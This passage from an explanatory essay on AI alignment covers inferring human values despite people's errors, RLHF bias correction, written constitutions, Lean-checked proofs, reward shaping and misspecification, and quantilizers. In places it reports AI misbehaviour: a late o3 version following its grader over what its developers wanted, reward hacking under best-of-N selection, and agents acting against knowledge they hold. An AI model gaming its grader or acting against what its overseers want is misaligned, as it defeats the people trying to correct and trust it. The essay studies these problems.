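Suppose the fancy jam has 3 more units of quality and costs 2 more units of money. With a quality weight of 1 and a price weight of 2, the shopper buys the ordinary jam, because the extra quality adds 3 and the extra price subtracts 4. Thinking of the purchase as a treat could change the choice either by raising the quality weight to 1.5 or by lowering the price weight to 1. Someone who sees only the choice can't tell which weight changed.

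According to the theory, thinking of a purchase as a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. All 12 language models in the experiment bought the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat. But when Sun and colleagues varied prices and qualities separately, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both expected changes. Although the experiment concerns how models choose, not how they predict people's choices, it shows why testing the second premise requires more than checking whether the outputs match.

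### Recognising mistakes

The closest test so far comes from Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They used a language model to estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias, then set the reliability β of that choice to

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which the method starts to distrust a choice and k is how sharply it does so. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

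The training data were questions designed to provoke well-known biases, and simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores the right answer higher only if correct choices are given more than three times the weight of biased ones. On the larger set of questions, the language model gave the right answer 42% of the time before training, about 2% after training with a fixed β, and 68% after training with the bias detector.

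The detector supplied a working error model that nobody had written by hand. On the larger set, though, the small model used as the detector got some biases backwards, mistaking the sound answer for the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out where to reverse its classifications. Right answers rose by over 80 percentage points where the detector was more than 85% accurate, but barely rose where it was close to guessing.

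But every question had a known right answer. In one, the Linda problem, people judge it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. A model can recognise this mistake from probability theory or from the many textbooks that discuss it, but neither would settle whether the dieter who eats the cake is making a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. Their method therefore applies an existing consensus about errors and doesn't test whether a model can go beyond it.

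Models do less well when they have to infer preferences themselves. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro watched demonstrations and had to name the preference behind them. It answered correctly about 63% of the time for preferences between single options and 52% for preferences about sequences.

### What people write about their own mistakes

Human text records people's judgements about choices as well as the choices themselves. The dieter may write the next morning that she wishes she had left the cake alone, and her friends may tell her that one slice does no harm. People also apologise, change their minds, give advice and explain why they did something they didn't want to do. A model that learns to use the word "mistake" as people do may acquire many of the normative assumptions that it couldn't learn from behaviour alone.

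Writing is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. The dieter could be writing about regret by reflex, whatever she values. But the theorem doesn't specify where the necessary assumptions come from, and ordinary language is a plausible source. It even includes exceptions to its own rules. For example, people know that someone who loses a sensible bet may regret it without having chosen badly, and that some apologies are insincere.

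These assumptions belong to whoever wrote the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements that came mostly from educated Americans, and reports that models agree with human judgements well in some languages and badly in others. Text also contains no direct report of a mistake that nobody has noticed. If every reviewer overlooks a flaw in a program, none of them will write about it. A model might still learn when people overlook things and apply this to new cases, which would be much more useful than a list of known errors.

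### Telling the distinction from common opinion

Suppose a test contains 1,000 choices, and in 900 of them common opinion about whether the choice was a mistake matches the chooser's own informed view. A model that has learned only common opinion will still score 90%. Only the other 100 cases can show whether it has learned anything more. They might include someone who gave up a well-paid job to join a monastery and is still glad ten years later, or a patient who took a popular remedy but would have refused it after reading the trial results.

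One way to collect such cases is to record people's decisions, ask a model which ones they will reverse on learning a particular fact, and then tell them the fact. A panel of other people should also predict which decisions will be reversed. If the model is right where most of the panel is wrong, it isn't just repeating what people generally think. Like the proposal to trust the choices people make after long thought, this test assumes that better-informed choices are closer to people's values.

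Another approach is to give people goals and then make them err. An experimenter could pay participants by a rule that the model never sees, put them under time pressure, and ask the model to infer the rule from what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar design with AI systems as the subjects. The researchers assigned each system a set of priorities, had it play games, and fitted its preferences and imperfections together. The joint fit predicted the system's later choices better than fitting preferences alone. The inferred priorities broadly matched the assigned ones but not their exact balance, possibly because the systems didn't follow their instructions perfectly.

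The wording of the stories should also vary, as in Schröder and colleagues' experiment. If a model classifies the same act as a lapse in one story and a preference in another, the reason should be a relevant difference between the stories, such as whether the person knew what was in the cake.

Passing all these tests would be good evidence for the second premise, at least for choices that people can later reconsider with better information. It would be weaker evidence on questions that no available information could settle, because a human simulator that predicts well-informed people would also pass the tests.

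### From answers to actions

A model that gives good answers may not act on them. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues in which models' stated and revealed preferences diverged substantially, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites other studies in which models' moral positions conflicted with their decisions.

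*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses wrongdoing by a person they may be close to, and separately asks models whether reporting it would be right, what people would do, and what the model itself would do. The study has no answers from real people, so it can't show whether the models' predictions about them are accurate.

A model, too, may contain relevant information that doesn't determine what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents could be acting badly while the information they needed for the task was still available in them. It also found that changing the text of an agent's reasoning could strongly redirect its actions. So evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge doesn't show that it will act well.

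Some of Barnett's readers thought his critics were too quick to say that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. One asked what observation could support that claim. This is a fair challenge, because inferring an AI system's values from its behaviour involves the same ambiguity as inferring a person's. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about people's preferences but asked whether powerful ones will do so robustly. They would need to have no competing aims, pursue what people want instead of their approval, and continue to do so under much stronger optimisation. A late version of o3 followed its grader when the grader's criteria differed from what OpenAI's leadership wanted, which is a reason to doubt that the second condition will hold.

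Developers can avoid relying on a model's own motives by using its answers to train or check another system. But that system will have an incentive to find cases where the answers are wrong, just as debaters have an incentive to find a judge's blind spots.

### Written principles

Some developers now write down principles for an AI system in ordinary language, in a document often called a constitution. A language model may then compare possible responses against the principles, and developers train the system on its judgments. This once seemed hopeless. In an older essay that Barnett quotes, Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an instruction to become friendly has to be turned into code, and that nothing in the machine already knows what the programmer means by it. A language model now provides much of that interpretation, which is a real gain.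 People can also read a constitution, argue about it and change a sentence, none of which is easy with a reward function that has billions of parameters.

Suppose an assistant is trained on the principle that it should help people do what they would want on reflection, and the dieter asks it to order a cake. It could order the cake, remind her of the diet first, or refuse. The principle doesn't specify when a request is a lapse, so the model has to infer this from what it has learned about dieters, cake and regret. The phrase "on reflection" therefore stands in for an unwritten error model. If a second principle requires the assistant to respect people's choices, the model also has to weigh the two principles against each other.

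A constitution therefore relies on the model interpreting the principles as its writers would, including in cases they never discussed. The writers can test this by recording their own verdicts on new cases before they see the model's. They should also vary the point of view and the order of the questions, since these can change verdicts in borderline cases. Comparing several models' verdicts is a weaker check, because models trained on similar text may misinterpret the principles in the same way.

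Yudkowsky would not want a language model's predictions of what people say about morality to govern a superintelligence. He would prefer it to have aims such as accepting correction or having little impact on the world, but he thinks the training data lacks them because people don't have such values themselves. One commenter replied that people do write about these ideas, and that accepting correction is mostly an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people say. Developers could then define the goal using a language model's concept of accepting correction, at least as a first approximation. The commenter thought it an important open question how well that concept would hold up as a system kept learning and met situations unlike those in its training.

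## Where less modelling is enough

With a constitution, developers leave the work of interpreting people to a language model. In some cases, however, they can skip most of that work because they only need to answer a narrower question. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) gives the general advice to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step."

Vapnik's example is a rule that sorts objects into two groups using n measurements of each. If the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, a statistician can estimate both distributions in full and then calculate the best boundary between the groups. This boundary is curved, with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, or 5,150 for a hundred measurements. A flat boundary needs only about a hundred, and Ronald Fisher suggested using one even when the best boundary is curved. Vapnik observes that the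 curved boundary seldom succeeds in practice when there are many measurements, because estimating it well can take a huge amount of data. In the lecture slides for *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, he contrasts identifying the function that produced the data with imitating it, which only requires predicting nearly as well as that function would.

Imitation is a problem for alignment because a model trained on the code reviewer's verdicts learns to predict approval rather than quality. Avoiding the general problem of modelling the reviewer's values and errors helps only if the data provide evidence about the code's quality, or if something other than the reviewer can assess it.

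### Proofs that a machine can check

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, dates the proof to 18 October and a version in Lean to the following day. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

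A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, rejecting the proof if any step fails. The result is the same whether the prover is a careful mathematician, a careless student or an AI system trying to deceive people, so nobody needs a model of the prover. A long argument with one hidden error can win a debate, because a debate follows only a single path through the argument, but the kernel will reject it because it checks every step.

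People's blind spots also don't affect the kernel. In the same announcement, OpenAI released a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve a basic problem in logic faster than a certain limit. Yang notes that researchers widely believed the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers assumed it. A panel of experts might have trusted that belief over an unfamiliar argument.

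The remaining question is whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. The statement "every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square" can be proved, because no even prime number is greater than two. Program specifications can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a specification allows a function to open a file only if the file's path begins with the safe folder's name. Lean could then certify the faulty folder check that ChatGPT wrote, because the code meets the specification.

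AI systems now often write the formal versions themselves. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model that found the results also wrote their Lean certificates. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on another 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of these came with a complete certificate, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

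Checking the statements is still much less work than checking the proofs. The ten earlier results filled 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader with the certificates can skip the arguments and concentrate on the formal statements and the definitions they use. Mathematicians can also test a statement by deriving known results from it. For local smoothing, they could check that the formal version implies the two-dimensional case, which Guth, Wang and Zhang proved in 2019. People's wishes are rarely worded this precisely, and a statement of them is rarely this easy to test. If the task is to write the program people want, most of the modelling problem becomes part of writing the specification.

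### Rewards that recommend the same actions

Some ambiguity about what a person values makes no difference to what an assistant should do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which differences between reward functions are harmless in this sense.

Their best-known example is potential shaping. It uses a discount rate γ, a number below one by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

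new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the Φ of each state after the first is added on the step into that state and subtracted on the step out. With discounting, the two amounts are equal and cancel, so the shaping rewards total −Φ(first state). This total is the same for every policy, so shaping never changes which policy is better.

Suppose a walker gets a reward of 10 for reaching a café two steps away, via a street corner. With γ = 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now let Φ be 100 at the corner and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is 90 for reaching the corner, −100 for turning back home and −90 for going on to the café. These rewards differ greatly from the original ones, but they give the same totals as long as γ is 0.9.

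| Plan | Original reward, γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward, γ = 0.9 | Original reward, γ = 0.8 | Shaped reward, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the café | 9 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| Walk between home and the corner forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.8 |

If the walker becomes less patient and γ falls to 0.8, going to the café is still optimal under the original reward, but pacing back and forth is optimal under the shaped reward. An assistant that had learned the shaped reward would have served the walker perfectly until γ fell.

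Potential shaping is harmless in every environment that keeps the same discount rate. Another kind of ambiguity can matter when the probabilities of outcomes change. Suppose a courier is equally likely to arrive early or late. A reward function that gives 4 for early and 0 for late makes the courier worth 2 on average, and so does one that gives 0 for early and 4 for late. Both rank the courier above an alternative worth 1. If a new road raises the chance of arriving early to 90%, the courier is worth 3.6 under the first function and 0.4 under the second, so only the first still ranks it above the alternative.

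Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete record of how someone behaves in a fixed environment leaves only these two kinds of ambiguity, provided the person follows the exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues applied to feedback. An assistant that will work only in that environment needs nothing more. But one reason to infer rewards instead of imitating people is to handle new environments. Skalse and colleagues also prove that wherever the probabilities of outcomes change, the old data may place no limit on the value the learned reward gives an action.

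Their results also show that people's mistakes can be informative. Suppose someone always chooses A over B and B over C. This fixes the order but doesn't show whether they would take B for certain over an even chance of A or C. If their choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, their error rates would reveal how much more they value one option than another. None of these results removes Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because they all assume a known planner.

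### Slightly wrong models of people

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Developers will therefore use models of people that are at least slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much these errors change the inferred reward.

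In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person leads to a large error in the inferred values. Suppose someone sets a heater's dial, which runs from 0 to 1, to exactly 0.9, and an algorithm infers that this person likes warmth. But suppose that people who like the cold are a billion times more likely than the algorithm assumes to choose a setting in a tiny range around 0.9. If the range is narrow enough, they still hardly ever choose a setting in it, so the algorithm's model of them is almost perfect. Yet a setting of 0.9 is strong evidence that someone likes the cold. Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a case for any task with continuous actions, any data and any assumed model.

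This construction places the person's oddities exactly where the observations happen to fall, which is unlikely in practice. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the numbers that define the reward vary, the log-probability of any choice must curve downwards by at least some amount c > 0. One consequence is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, and if the data determine a unique reward,

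average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the choices the model predicts from the true reward.

For example, suppose program A is better than B by 1.10. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a reviewer will pick A 75% of the time, but this reviewer is more reliable and picks it 80% of the time. The inferred gap is 1.39, so the squared error is 0.29², or about 0.08. The divergence is 0.007. If the gap can't be larger than 2 in either direction, c is about 0.105, and the bound on the squared error is 0.13. The error is tolerable, and a better model of the reviewer would reduce the divergence and, in proportion, the bound.

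When the reviewer misses a flaw worth 2, the true gap is −0.61, the formula predicts 35% instead of 80%, and the divergence is about 0.42, sixty times as large as before. The bound allows a serious error here, and one occurs. Calculating the divergence requires knowing the true reward, so anyone relying on the bound needs an independent reason to think the model is nearly right.

The bounds can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues derive a bound for people who discount the future at a different rate than the model assumes. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.98, this bound guarantees only that the divergence is at most 200.

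Their experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played a version of the video game Lunar Lander, landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the algorithm had to infer the pad's position. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, treated it as the real player, and tried a series of models of the player between near-perfect play and the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in the position.

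Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes about how people act do no harm. If an algorithm assumes the exponential rule with the wrong β, the inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly. If the developer needs only the best policy, the algorithm still works when the person follows any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely. An algorithm that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no mistakes in that assumption.

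*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the probabilities of outcomes can produce a reward function that is nearly unrelated to the true one. In the walker example, if Φ is 1,000 at the corner instead of 100, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to make pacing the best choice under the shaped reward. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so even smaller errors in γ can have the same effect.

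The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close by this measure but imply opposite recommendations. Their own measure treats them as opposites. Which measure is better depends on why someone's choices are nearly even. A wrong recommendation does little harm if the person hardly cares, but it could do a lot if they care a great deal and choose almost at random.

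The other difference is how many reward functions are possible. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, so an algorithm can confuse the true one with a heavily shaped version. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and shaping can't turn the reward for one position into the reward for another. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but then someone has to make sure the true one is still included.

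### Limiting how hard an AI system optimises

A developer can also limit the damage from a wrong reward without correcting it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a trusted person would take each action. It ranks the actions by how good they seem and picks at random from the top tenth, or some other share, instead of taking the top one.

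Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let h(a) be the harm it does, which is zero or more. The best tenth has a total probability of 0.1, so picking from it multiplies the probability of each action there by 10 and reduces all the others to zero. Therefore

expected harm = sum over the best tenth of 10 × P(a) × h(a) ≤ 10 × (sum over all actions of P(a) × h(a))

The inequality holds because the actions left out of the first sum can't have negative harm. The second sum is the trusted person's expected harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times as large. If the person's is 0.001, the quantilizer's is at most 0.01. The proof never uses the value of h(a) for any action, so nobody has to list the possible harms or know which actions cause them.

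Suppose a trusted engineer is equally likely to write any of 1,000 plans. One of them would be a disaster, and it is also the plan that seems best.

| The system picks at random from | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 0.1% |
| The best 10% | 1% |
| The best 1% | 10% |
| Only the best plan | 100% |

The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains why this is the best available guarantee. If a system takes some action more than ten times as often as the trusted person, all the harm might come from that action, and the tenfold limit on harm would fail. Among systems that take no action more than ten times as often as the person, a quantilizer achieves the highest apparent value, because it puts as much probability as it can on the actions that seem best.

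The common practice of generating N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the N, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single attempt. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers therefore raises the expected harm at most sixteenfold, however bad the reward model is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies using pessimistic scores to reduce reward hacking further in this setting, though its proofs cover only a deliberately simplified model.

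A quantilizer still requires trust in its base distribution. *Embedded Agency (2019)* asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. It also warns that picking from a smaller share of the distribution may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. A company could examine past decisions to estimate how often the engineer's plans go wrong, but it would count only the harms it recognised. The tenfold limit still applies to harms that nobody recognises. If engineers write the faulty folder check in 1% of their programs, a quantilizer will write it in at most 10%, though nobody would know that either figure was so high.

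A learned imitation of the trusted person may be less trustworthy than the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do (2024)* studies this problem in systems that are penalized for departing from such an imitation. In unfamiliar situations, a cautious imitator can't rule out actions that the person would never take. Suppose the person would take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, but the imitator assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. A quantilizer based on the imitator might then take the action 1% of the time, compared with at most 0.001% for one based on the person. The paper proposes an imitator that assigns a low probability to anything the person might never do, and asks for help when too few options remain. This reduces the trust required, but people must stay available to answer.

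The guarantee also has limits that better data can't remove. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose six steps are harmless separately but disastrous together, and the trusted person takes each a tenth of the time, independently of the others. The person will take all six about once in a million attempts. If each step seems like the best option when it comes up, a quantilizer that picks from the best tenth each time will always take all six.

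Hidden benefits cause another difficulty because they can offset hidden costs in the average. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and half have a hidden cost of 1, so the average is zero. The best tenth might consist entirely of actions with the hidden cost, and its average cost would then be 1, which is more than ten times zero. The same LessWrong post argues that quantilization suits tasks where hidden effects are mainly costs and where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

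*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel (2017)* applies the idea to an agent that sometimes observes a false reward. Suppose 100 states each appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, but five of them actually give zero. An agent that always picks the state with the highest apparent reward may pick one of the five. An agent that picks among the 100 at random gets at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 on average. The designer needs to know how many errors there are but not where they are, as with the limit on a judge's error rate in debate.

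### Narrow tasks

When a task has only a few possible goals, a crude model of people may be enough to tell them apart. Suppose an observer knows that a walker is going to either a café or a station, and that the two are equally likely. At each of ten junctions, one turning leads towards the café and the other towards the station, and the walker turns towards the café eight times. The observer should conclude that the walker is going to the café whether people take the right turning 60% of the time or 90%, but the assumed rate greatly affects how confident the observer should be. The odds in favour of the café are about 11 to 1 (1.5⁶) at 60% and more than 500,000 to 1 (9⁶) at 90%.

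Skalse and Abate (2022) allow that a model of behaviour can perhaps be completely correct, but only in narrow domains. It can still be unclear whether a task is that narrow. The walker may be going to a library beyond the café, or may care more about avoiding a busy road than about arriving quickly. The observer can test the first possibility by watching whether the walker stops at the café. Testing the second would require a wider set of candidates or a conversation with the walker. An assistant for planning a city would face far more possibilities, and most of them would be harder to test.

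### Randomised experiments

Experimenters can sometimes design a study so that they don't need to model the causes of error. Suppose a reviewer favours whichever program comes first, by an unknown amount. A developer could toss a coin before each comparison to decide the order, which is easier than estimating the bias and correcting for it.

If the bias towards the first program is worth 1 on the reward scale, the reviewer will pick the first of two equally good programs 73% of the time. With a random order, each program is first half the time, so each wins 50% of comparisons. If program A is better by 1.39, it wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, for an average of 76%. Without the bias, it would win 80%. Randomising makes the gap look slightly smaller but doesn't change which program wins more often, whatever the size of the bias.

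The same approach can show whether a change helps. Suppose a company takes 400 programs with known flaws and uses a coin to decide which ones reviewers will check with a checklist. Whether a reviewer finds a flaw also depends on how quickly they work, how difficult the code is, and causes nobody has thought of. But the coin toss is unrelated to any of these, so on average they affect both groups equally. If reviewers find 60% of the flaws with the checklist and 45% without it, the estimated benefit is 15 percentage points. With 200 programs in each group, the margin of error from chance alone is about ten points, which the company can calculate without a theory of how reviewers work.

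The experiment still doesn't show whether the outcome measures what people care about or whether the result applies elsewhere. The checklist may help reviewers find planted flaws but not the flaws that AI systems produce. If the company had measured approval instead of the share of flaws found, even a perfectly randomised experiment could have favoured a change that made bad programs more convincing. Randomisation also works only for things an experimenter can assign. An experimenter can pay participants to pursue a temporary goal, but can't assign them values at random.

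### What takes the place of the model

In each of these cases, something less demanding replaces a full model of people. Sometimes it is an outside check that doesn't depend on human judgement in the same way, such as Lean's kernel or a coin toss. Sometimes it is a weaker goal. A developer who needs only the best policy in one environment can ignore differences that would matter elsewhere, and a developer who accepts ten times the harm a trusted person would cause doesn't have to identify the harmful actions. Similarly, a covering belief model can correct an evaluator's feedback without matching the evaluator's real beliefs.

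In other cases, the only modelling left is an assumption that someone can test. Mathematicians can test a formal statement by deriving known results from it, and an observer can test an inferred reward by checking whether it still predicts the walker's route in a second environment. We can then answer the third of our four questions about any method, whether anyone can check the condition it depends on, but not always the fourth, about the effort required. For example, showing that a base distribution leads to disaster less than once in a million decisions would take about three million decisions without a disaster.

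These features can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. A company could have a quantilizer choose among programs that its engineers might write, require a proof that each program opens no file outside the safe folder, and send a random sample to specialists. The proof would exclude the faulty folder check, which the quantilizer might otherwise make ten times as common. The specialists might notice a flaw that the specification doesn't mention. The quantilizer would keep any remaining flaw to at most about ten times its frequency in the engineers' own work, as long as the proof requirement excluded few of their programs. If it excluded half, the limit would double to twenty times.
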